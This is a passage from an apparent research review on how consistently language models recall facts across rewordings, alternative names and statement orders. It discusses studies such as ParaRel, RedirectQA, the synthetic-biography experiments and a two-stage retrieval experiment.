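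Whether sensitivity to awkward language is a fault of the test or of the model is partly a matter of judgment. Hagström and colleagues argue that a model should give the same factual answers despite slips this mild, since people easily understand them. That is reasonable, especially as many users write imperfect sentences. But a score that mixes awkward and fluent wordings shouldn't be used to estimate how models handle fluent ones.

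Clues in the subject's name, by contrast, make models look more consistent. The name "Nokia N9", for example, includes the manufacturer, so the answer is easy to guess however the question is phrased. In nine relations where such clues are common, BERT-large was 81% consistent on facts with a clue and 55% on facts without one. The largest LLaMA scored 86% and 76%. The smallest LLaMA scored 87% on facts with a clue, so within these relations greater size improved consistency only on facts without one.

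LAMA, the earlier test on which ParaRel builds, has the same problem. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found in *E-BERT* that the subject's name contained the answer in 12% of LAMA's facts. The share was 81% for facts about manufacturers, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. When they removed the facts with the answer in the name, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3%.

People's names can give subtler clues. BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To find such cases, Poerner and colleagues prompted BERT for the language in which each part of a person's name was common, and removed the fact if the correct answer was among its top three predictions. Accuracy on the remaining facts fell further, to 20.2%.

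A guess based on a name can also survive rewording. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, filled ParaRel's templates with invented names, so the models could not have memorised facts about them. They counted an answer as stable if it was among the model's three most probable under at least five wordings, a looser standard than giving the same first answer every time. For each of three models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, they collected more than 8,000 examples of stable answers that seemed to rest on a cue in the name or the template. For instance, a model might answer under several wordings that the invented Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea. High consistency on birthplaces or nationalities is therefore weak evidence that a model knows facts about the people named.

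These distortions make ParaRel's headline numbers less reliable, but they don't explain all of the inconsistency. The largest LLaMA still gave inconsistent answers on about a quarter of pairs when the answer lists didn't overlap, when both sentences were idiomatic, or when the name gave no clue to the answer. The study made each of these comparisons separately, on different sets of relations, so its results don't show how inconsistent the model would be with all three problems removed.

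Some of the remaining disagreement also arose because the models could not decline to answer, so a model that had never learned a fact had to guess under each wording. But even for facts that the largest LLaMA got right under at least one wording, 27% of pairs disagreed. ParaRel therefore supports the claim that these models could answer correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. It is a much less reliable measure of how often that would happen with the questions people ordinarily ask.

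## Fact frequency and the names of things: RedirectQA

ParaRel changes the sentence around a name but keeps the name the same. People call the same thing by different names, such as "The New York Times" and "NYT", and one name may appear far more often than the other in a model's training data. The model could therefore answer a question correctly when it uses one name but not when it uses the other.

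How often a fact appears in a model's training data clearly affects whether the model gets it right. Whether frequency also makes answers consistent is harder to establish, because most studies of frequency test each fact with only one phrasing.

### Frequency and accuracy

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated checker compared the references with catalogues such as OpenAlex, and a language model judged whether they fitted the topic. The two results together gave a quality score between 0 and 1. The topics ranged from energy, with about 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

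quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Take Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works. The sum in brackets is 1.48 × 2.61 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19 = 1.47, so the predicted quality is 0.81. For rural school dropout, the prediction drops to 0.35. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the two predictions are 0.26 and 0.04.

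The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality, and model size alone accounts for 42%. The number of works is only a stand-in for the models' training data, and it is biased because a topic with a million works also has far more correct references to choose from. The citation counts of the correct references are better evidence. If frequency drives recall, small models should recall mainly famous papers. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, and those from the 405B version had a median of 806.

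The effect of frequency can disappear both in models that do very well and in models that do poorly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, but across all 24 topics the rank correlation between its score and the number of works was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since most of its references were right whatever the topic. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% of the reference facts about an entity, whether the entity was popular or obscure. DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, recalled 35% for obscure entities and 47% for popular ones.

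The curve's slope is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the quality, so a small shift along the curve changes q most when q is near 0.5. If an unfamiliar phrasing causes a small downward shift, rewording should most harm answers about moderately common facts, while answers about very rare facts should stay consistently wrong. The study used a single prompt and did not test this.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, could count how often facts appeared in OLMo-7B's training text because its developers published the text, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many stages of training. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object. At the last checkpoint, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct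 recall. The correlation was weak after about 41 billion tokens of training but had reached 0.95 by 125 billion. In English, the model recalled about 80% of the facts after 209 billion tokens and improved little over the next 1.5 trillion.

Frequency is a much poorer predictor of whether the model will recall any single fact. The best cut-off for English, 108 documents, correctly sorted 82% of the facts into recalled and not recalled. Since the model recalled about 80% of the facts, guessing "recalled" every time would have done almost as well.

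The model also recalled some facts that were rare in the language of the question, including 238 Korean facts below the Korean cut-off of 402 documents. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. Many of them concern relations with few possible answers, such as continent or religion, so some may be lucky guesses. But the model's vectors for these facts were closer to their English counterparts than the vectors for rare facts it got wrong were to theirs, which supports transfer. If so, a model can use what it learned under one string to answer a question that contains another.

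All of this evidence is correlational, and frequent facts could be easier for other reasons. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed the frequencies directly. They trained small, 163-million-parameter models on ordinary text mixed with solved comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. Ordinary text mentions a few countries very often and most of them rarely. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country they had met more often. When the researchers evened out the mentions, this tendency became much weaker. Later the models chose by position, picking the country named first or the one named last. With enough solved examples, they eventually learned to pick the larger one.

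A model that always picks the more frequent country gives the same wrong answer, "France", whether the question is "Between France and Brazil" or "Between Brazil and France". A model that picks purely by position changes its answer whenever the order changes, and is right exactly half the time. Chan and colleagues found the same order of stages in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every stage appeared in every task. In the small models, the early preference for frequent countries shrank but never vanished.

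### What it means for a fact to be represented linearly

Frequency is also related to how a model gets from a subject to an answer. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers contain a vector for Miles Davis, and its last layer contains a vector from which it produces "trumpet". The computation in between is long and complicated. For some relations, however, a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

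o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the subject's vector, o is the answer's vector, W is a fixed grid of numbers and b is a fixed vector. The model represents the relation linearly if the same W and b work for every musician, for example by turning the vector for Cat Stevens into the vector for "guitar".

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to calculate an edit to the vector for Miles Davis that would make the model answer "guitar", and measured how often such edits succeeded. Across relations in OLMo-7B, the success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object occur together in the training text, and at 0.66 with how often the subject occurs. Success typically exceeded 90% once the subject-object pairs in a relation had occurred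 about 1,000 times each on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, success did not depend on how early in training the pairs reached the threshold.

A model can recall facts without this structure. Given five solved examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average.

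A fixed route from subject to answer could help frequent facts survive rewording, much as reliance on the subject may explain BERT's consistency on capitals. This is a hypothesis, because Merullo and colleagues did not compare wordings. Such a route would also keep the answer the same when the subject is given another name, but only if both names led to similar subject vectors.

### One fact under two names

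Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested changes of name on a large scale. Their dataset, RedirectQA, uses Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". Editors label many redirects by type, such as birth name, initialism or misspelling. The team chose 33 labels that mark real variation in names and left out redirects such as those from a book to its author.

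RedirectQA contains 14,672 Wikidata facts covering 16 types of relation. Each fact has a question with the standard name (the article's title) and at least one with an alternative name, making 15,888 pairs of questions. Within a pair, only the name of the subject changes. For example, one question asks for the occupation of David Guetta and the other for that of Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, answered "DJ" to the first and "actor" to the second.

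A pair counts as consistent if the model is right both times or wrong both times. Two different wrong answers therefore count as consistent, as they do in Srikanth and colleagues' measure.

In a preliminary test, the team added redirects to PopQA, an older set of questions about entities, and put 14,489 pairs to Pythia-12B.

| | Right under the alternative name | Wrong under the alternative name |
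|---|---|---|
| Right under the standard name | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong under the standard name | 608 | 6,775 |

The model went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in 23.7% of pairs. This figure makes it look more consistent than it was, because in nearly half of all pairs it was wrong under both names. Of the pairs it got right under the standard name, it got 40% wrong under the alternative. The two results agreed in 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if success under one name were unrelated to success under the other. The chance-corrected agreement is 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

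The main experiment covered 13 models, from Pythia-410M to Qwen 3 30B and GPT-4o-mini. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026. Consistency depended heavily on the kind of alternative name.

| Kind of alternative name | Example | Number of names | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | 4,928 | Highest |
| Typical error | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 | Usually in between |
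| Other name or abbreviation | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | 8,667 | Lowest |

Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Long versions of names were easier, perhaps because they often keep words from the standard name. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, with exceptions, and even the strongest models changed some answers. The pattern was much the same when the team reworded the questions themselves.

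Other studies fit this ordering. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three models reliably matched slightly misspelled names of public figures to the right person. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that models in several families generally recalled fewer facts when the context indicated an entity without naming it, although the drop was smaller for larger models.

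Changing the name sometimes turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Pythia-12B answered baseball when asked which sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II. The title that Wikipedia's editors prefer is therefore not always the name that works best for a model. A test that uses only standard names can overlook failures that occur with other names, and can also miss facts that the model can recall.

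A model may change its answer for reasons other than failing to connect a name with a fact it knows. The alternative names include 977 surnames and 395 given names, which may fit many people. The team removed names identical to another entity's main English label in Wikidata, but a surname or initialism can be ambiguous without matching such a label. A new name may also change the model's guess, since the work on Italian-sounding and French-sounding names showed that a model can guess a fact from the name alone. Both effects are probably stronger for nicknames and abbreviations than for a missing accent, so they may explain part of the difference between kinds of name.

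Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belong to the same entity, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" Its accuracy, averaged over true and false matches, was 52%, barely above chance. It was also close to chance on spelling variants, even though these were the safest kind of change in the main test. A model can evidently treat two spellings alike without being able to confirm that they are equivalent. But the spelling questions were hard, because the team made some of the false matches by replacing one character at random, and the result is difficult to tell from a real misspelling.

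### Separating a name from the thing it names

Suppose two singers' nicknames each occur 100 times in the training text. One singer also appears 100,000 times under other names, and the other only 100 times. If a model stored facts separately for every string, it should do about equally well with both nicknames. If it stored facts by entity and recognised every name perfectly, only the total number of mentions should matter, and changing the name should never change the answer.

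To see which account is more accurate, the team used ten models whose training text is public. A program linked mentions in the text to Wikipedia entities. Entity frequency is the number of times an entity is mentioned under any of its names, and name frequency is the number of times it is mentioned under the exact name in the question. Both were positively correlated with accuracy in every model. For Pythia-12B, the correlations were 0.22 for entity frequency and 0.18 for name frequency. These are far below the 0.93 for OLMo-7B, probably because they were calculated across individual questions, while the OLMo figure relates frequency to a probability of recall over many facts.

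Entities that are mentioned often tend to have names that appear often, so the two frequencies are correlated. To account for this, a partial correlation takes accuracy and one frequency, removes from each whatever the other frequency predicts linearly, and correlates what remains. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Standard names: entity frequency | Standard names: name frequency | Alternative names: entity frequency | Alternative names: name frequency |
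|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

With standard names, entity frequency still predicted accuracy after the adjustment, but name frequency added nothing useful. With alternative names, both usually helped predict it. Reading about Stevie Wonder thus seems to improve a model's answers to questions that call him Stevland Hardaway Judkins, which should not happen if the model stored facts separately for each name. But the frequency of the alternative name also matters, and answers often change with the name, so the facts are not fully independent of the name.

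For alternative names, the partial correlation for entity frequency fell from 0.13 to 0.07 as size increased across the four OLMo 2 models, while the one for name frequency rose from 0.08 to 0.11. Perhaps the larger models have learned most of the facts about well-covered entities, so more of their remaining errors come from failing to link a name to its entity. Four models from one family are too few to settle this.

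The conclusion is reasonable, but the effects are small. A partial correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The analysis also covers only about a seventh of the questions, because the team had to drop every case where the program found no mention of the entity or of the exact name. When they kept only alternative names with more than ten mentions, entity frequency still mattered in all ten models. Name frequency still had a significant effect in OLMo 2, but not in the Pythia models or in OpenSciRef, another family of open models.

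Counting errors are a more serious concern. *LMEnt* (2025) found that searching for an entity's standard name misses many relevant passages, especially for moderately frequent entities. A program that links names to entities should do better, but it will also make mistakes. If the counts for individual names are less accurate than the totals for entities, entity frequency could act as a proxy for a name's true frequency and look more important than it is. An experiment that varied the frequency of each name independently would avoid this problem.

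### Equivalent statements in opposite directions

Frequency can also make a model accept a statement and reject its logical equivalent. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OLMo2-13B, which accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona.

The team used four relations that hold in both directions, such as being married or sharing a border. They counted mentions of each entity in Dolma, a public collection of training text, and paired entities mentioned at least 100,000 times with rarer ones. The table shows how often OLMo2-32B answered "Yes" when the question named the frequent entity first and when it named the rarer one first.

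| Relation | Mentions of the rarer entity | Frequent entity first | Rare entity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Spouse | 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Sibling | Up to 1,000 | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Sibling | 10,000 to 100,000 | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| Twinned town | Up to 1,000 | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Shared border | Up to 1,000 | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The gap was widest for married couples with one famous partner. For siblings, it nearly disappeared once the less famous one had at least 10,000 mentions. When both entities were frequent, the order made no significant difference for any relation. For spouses, the model answered "Yes" 66.6% of the time in the database's order and 67.3% in reverse. Unequal frequency therefore seems to matter more here than low frequency alone. He and colleagues suggest that text usually puts the famous person first, as the subject of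 the sentence, so models are trained more on that order. They did not check this by counting which person comes first in text. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed similar asymmetries.

These percentages don't measure the share of facts that the model knows. The team tried up to six names for each entity, or as many as 36 combinations, and counted a fact as recognised if the model said "Yes" to any of them. With that many tries, it is likely that some facts passed by luck, as with any-wording accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The comparison between the two directions is more reliable because both used the same procedure, but the effect of order depended on the relation. Order had almost no effect for borders with rare places, where the model rarely said "Yes" in either direction.

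### Text that a model has already seen

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) found no benefit from earlier exposure to the test sentences. It asked models whether conclusions from medical abstracts state a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Half of the sentences came from the Pile, which was used to train six of the seven models, and half from abstracts published after 2024. GPT-4o-mini wrote five paraphrases of each sentence.

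The researchers measured consistency by correlating the probabilities a model gave to the answer options under different wordings of the same sentence. For Pythia-12B, the average correlation was about 0.02 for both old and new sentences, and the other models trained on the Pile were also not clearly more consistent on the old ones. Qwen-7B was much more consistent, at 0.71 to 0.78, although it was not trained on the Pile.

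This result conflicts less with the evidence on frequency than it may seem. The six models trained on the Pile were right between 17% and 25% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. If a model is guessing, it has no settled answer that more exposure could make stable. The researchers conclude that the models lack structured knowledge of causes, but the low scores could also mean these older models handled the multiple-choice format badly.

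A sentence can also be seen in training without being frequent there. One from a medical abstract may have occurred only a few times in the Pile, and Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues cite earlier findings that reliable memorisation takes more than 100 repetitions. Repeating one sentence may also teach a model less than presenting the same fact in varied wording. The new sentences use much the same medical vocabulary as the old ones, so they were hardly unfamiliar.

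The most important difference is probably the task. The models were given the whole sentence to classify, so remembering it from training would not have supplied the label. RedirectQA's questions, by contrast, leave out the answer, so the model has to recall it. Frequency does matter for causal questions that require recall. *CommonWhy* (2026) tested models on questions about why something is true of a particular entity, and every model did worse when the entity was rare.

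## Varied wording in the training text: the synthetic biographies

Facts that appear often in natural text usually appear in many different wordings. Many web pages give Abraham Lincoln's birthplace in varied phrasings, while an obscure politician's may appear only in one official biography and a few copies of it. If a model answers more reliably about Lincoln, the reason could be the number of mentions or their variety, and counting mentions doesn't show which. Web text may also contain the test question along with its answer, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from a biography.

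In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided both problems by inventing 100,000 people and controlling every sentence about them in the training text.

### The experiment

Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where the employer is based. A program chose the attributes at random, except the employer's city, which depends on the employer. It then wrote a six-sentence biography, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. In one example, the first sentence is "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and the fifth gives her employer as Meta Platforms.

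Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter model, similar to GPT-2, from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but who were not in any of the training questions. They counted only exact answers as correct.

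| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, in random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in random orders | 96.6% |

Training lasted the same number of steps in each case, so the model read about each person roughly 540 times, either in one biography repeated 540 times or in five biographies repeated about 108 times each. The improvement therefore came from variety, not extra repetition. Much of it came from reordering the sentences, which helped more than rewording them.

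Poor memorisation cannot explain the low scores. The model predicted the attribute words in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy, and a model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Even 9.7% overstates how well the model did. It got 33% of birth dates right, probably because the date always came straight after the name, and always answering "New York" would be correct for 13.7% of the employers' cities.

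Because the questions had only one wording per attribute, the experiment tested whether a model could give a fact in a new form, not whether its answers agreed across paraphrases. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li came closer to testing rewording by asking for two attributes at once. Some models could answer when asked which company Anya worked for and where, but failed when asked where she worked and for which company. These models had been trained on biographies that always gave the company first. After training on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, models were almost perfect in either order.

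In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) tested whether tiny models trained on artificial text could recall facts in unfamiliar surroundings. Each of 100 facts was a pair of symbols inserted into random sequences of ten different kinds. The researchers varied how many kinds each fact appeared in during training, then tested it in the others. Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar kinds of sequence, but with very little variety, some never learned to recall them in unfamiliar kinds, however long training continued. More variety slowed learning at first but improved results later. The sequences had no meaning, so this is evidence about training in general more than about paraphrase.

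### Adding questions to pretraining

Training a model on similar questions can evidently make up for a lack of variety in the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one fixed-order biography per person.

However, the mixture was unrealistic because questions and answers made up 80% of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of the training text for Meta's original LLaMA came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The model also learned in an unusual order. It first learned the answers to the questions it was given, then gradually connected them to the biographies, and only later could answer questions about the remaining people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam with past papers.

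### Where the model stores an attribute

To find out why variety helped, Allen-Zhu and Li used a method called probing to examine the model's internal vectors. They took the last layer's vector at six points in a biography, each just before an attribute, and trained a linear classifier to predict, for example, the person's employer from that vector. They kept the model fixed except for a small adjustment to the input layer. If the classifier can predict the employer from the vector at a given point, that vector already contains information about the employer.

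For a model trained on one fixed-order biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time at the earlier points, which is close to guessing. Just before the employer's name, its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. By then the birth date, birth city, university and major had appeared in the text. The model seems to have learned that someone born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta. This is enough to recite the biography, but a question about Anya's employer contains only her name.

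For a model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies, the classifier was almost perfect at the first point, before the text had given any of the attributes. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word from the words before it. In a fixed-order biography, the same details always come before the employer, so the model can rely on any of them. When the order changes, the name is the only detail that always comes first.

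In a second test, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's name and used a probe to try to read the six attributes from the resulting vector. The probe's accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. However, the same changes to the training text improved both the probe's accuracy and the model's answers, which makes the explanation more convincing. The explanation also fits the linear route from subject to answer that Merullo and colleagues found for frequent facts, which could make answers less sensitive to rewording.

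### Varied text about other people

Most people on the web don't have five different biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added a second group of 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied and shuffled biographies each. Each person in the original group had one biography, in a random order. They pretrained a model on both groups, fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only, and tested it on the original group.

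Adding the celebrities raised accuracy on the original group from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about the original group had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a LLaMA model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probing showed that the original group's attributes had also become easier to predict from the model's internal representations of their names. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to link attributes to names, and did the same for the original group.

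This could help explain how models learn facts that appear on only one or two web pages. However, the benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for instance when only the celebrities' sentences were shuffled. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books did not solve the problem at all. Varied text about film stars may therefore help a model learn about obscure actors but do little to help it learn about chemical compounds.

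### Models that fill gaps

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether sentence order matters less when a model can use the words on both sides of a gap, as BERT can. They changed their GPT-2 model to read in both directions and trained it to fill gaps. After fine-tuning, it did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, even with varied biographies and twice as much training.

They attribute this to answers made of several related words. If the text reads "Bellevue, WA" and the city is hidden, the state is a strong clue, so the model learns to link the two words to each other instead of to the person. The month, day and year of a birth date give no clues to one another, and many majors are single words. This problem probably doesn't explain BERT's inconsistency on ParaRel, because ParaRel includes only single-token answers.

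Some models that learn by filling gaps do not need varied wording. In *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) taught new facts to masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden words over several steps. These models could answer questions about the facts without training on paraphrases, while ordinary models, which predict the next word, needed paraphrases. The ordinary models also stopped needing them when Pan and colleagues trained them to restore a passage from a version with words missing.

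### Repeated and varied facts in Qwen3

The biography models were trained only on the biographies. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) added invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained on a large body of ordinary text. One such fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers compared training on the same statement, repeated in two formats, with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

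They marked each answer both strictly and leniently. Strict marking required the exact conclusion the question asked for, while lenient marking also accepted an answer that stated the fact correctly but didn't answer the question. (Strict marking applies to one answer at a time, unlike strict accuracy.) One question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passed under lenient marking, but to pass under strict marking, an answer had to say that the container would melt.

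Scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples. With repetition, the models had often learned to state a fact but not to apply it. Repeating the statement for eight times as many steps did not reliably help.

However, the gap came from questions that required the model to apply the fact, combine it with other knowledge or contrast it with what is normally true. Questions that only asked for the fact, including paraphrased ones, were already easy after repetition. The study is therefore good evidence that variety helps a model use a fact, but weak evidence that it helps the model answer reworded questions about it.

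Repetition probably worked so much better here than in the biographies because Qwen3 had already learned how questions relate to statements, and because each new fact was a single sentence, with no list of other details that the model could wrongly use as clues.

Some of the varied examples worked out consequences of the fact, which could have taught the models how to apply it. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so examples that worked out consequences were not needed to narrow it.

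Later training also disrupted earlier facts less when it used varied examples. After the 4-billion-parameter model had learned 20 facts one at a time, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if the training used repetition and 46% if it used varied examples. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose between repetition and varied examples independently for an earlier fact and for ten later ones. Only the choice for the later facts made a clear difference. Accuracy on the earlier fact was 8% to 9% when they taught the later facts by repetition and 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. Repetition also changed the model's parameters more, which may explain part of the effect.

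### From invented people to web text

In the biography experiments, the model was trained only on biographies and saw each person hundreds of times. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested more realistic conditions by inserting invented passages into the ordinary pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each passage appeared ten times, either word for word or reworded each time. The researchers then measured how likely a model was to correctly complete a sentence from the passage, and how likely it was to correctly complete a paraphrase of that sentence.

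When the model was trained on identical copies, the probability rose more for the original sentence than for its paraphrase, and varied wording almost eliminated this difference. This is the most direct evidence here that varied training text makes a model less sensitive to wording. But varied wording did not make the model better at the paraphrases overall. Identical copies at first produced larger gains on both kinds of sentence, but the model then lost those gains faster, and the two methods ended at a similar level.

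Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, offer an explanation for the biographies' much more favourable result. They trained OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on recent research papers, court opinions and medical cases mixed with general text. The benefit of paraphrases depended on the batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update of its parameters. In small batches, a model that saw the same document repeatedly soon overfitted, learning the exact text at the expense of more general knowledge. Paraphrases delayed this, and so did larger batches, which contained more unrelated text. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96 for the biographies, while Chang and colleagues mostly used 2,048.

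At a batch size of 1,024, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 37.2% of multiple-choice questions about stated facts correctly after training on repeated documents and 37.5% after training on paraphrases. When Lee and colleagues replaced some of this text with explanations of the same material in the style of a blog, a textbook and a question-and-answer site, accuracy rose to 40.3%. Using only those explanations raised it to 42.3%. In large-scale training, a model may learn a fact better from different explanations than from synonyms and rearranged sentences. This test lasted only 100 steps, so the results may not hold for a full pretraining run.

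Developers already use rewriting on a large scale. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes its own study material, including paraphrases and analogies. The system has produced a trillion tokens of text based on Wikipedia. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports how an early version of a trillion-parameter model scored on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after training on the original text ten times, 27.4% after training on one rewritten version ten times, and 28.9% after training on ten rewritten versions once each.

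More than two thirds of that gain came with a single rewritten version, which the model also saw ten times. Using ten versions instead of one added only 1.6 points. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from a clearer or more suitable style rather than from variety. Each SimpleQA question also has only one wording, so the test cannot show whether the extra versions made the model's answers more consistent.

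## Learning how to answer a form of request: a two-stage experiment

When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about some of their invented people into pretraining, the model could also answer questions about the others. A model may therefore learn how to answer a kind of request separately from the facts themselves. If so, some failures have two possible explanations. Suppose a model trained on the sentence "The capital of X is Y" correctly completes "The capital of X is" but fails on the list entry "- Capital of X:". It may have learned the fact too weakly to recall it outside the familiar sentence, or it may have learned the fact well but never learned to answer list entries.

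Weak learning is a plausible explanation. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) describes a test in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned more and more invented facts, and errors on paraphrased questions rose earlier than errors on direct ones. Ordinary training can't show which explanation is right in a given case, because a model learns a fact and the form it comes in at the same time. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee taught the two separately.

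### The two stages

Most of the experiments used Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, the researchers trained two copies of the model on the same 1,000 facts. One copy, the statement-only model, received each fact only as a statement, such as "The capital of A is B." The other, the five-form model, received each fact as a statement, a labelled entry ("Capital of A: B"), a question with an answer, a short dialogue and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B"). Both copies received the same amount of text.

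In the second stage, both copies received identical training on the other 1,000 facts, so any difference in the results must come from the first stage. These facts were all written as statements and mixed with Wikipedia text, and each came up about eleven times. Jang and colleagues then tested both copies on 300 of these facts in eight request forms, seven of which had appeared in neither stage. The table gives averages over eight training runs, and an answer counts as correct only if it begins with the exact name of the capital.

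| Request | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (the trained statement) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
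| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both models completed the trained statement almost perfectly, with no detectable difference in the probability they assigned to the right answer. But the statement-only model never answered the list entry correctly, while the five-form model almost always did. Weak learning doesn't explain this failure, because the statement-only model had learned the facts as well as the five-form model by every measure taken on the trained statement.

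The result is less general than the 97.7% suggests. The list entry differs from the first stage's labelled entry only by a dash, and "The capital of X:" ends the same way as the instruction. The five-form model improved much less on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any first-stage form. They are also the only requests in the table that name the country before "capital", an order none of the five forms used. The first stage therefore taught the model to answer close variants of the forms it contained, but not every wording of the question.

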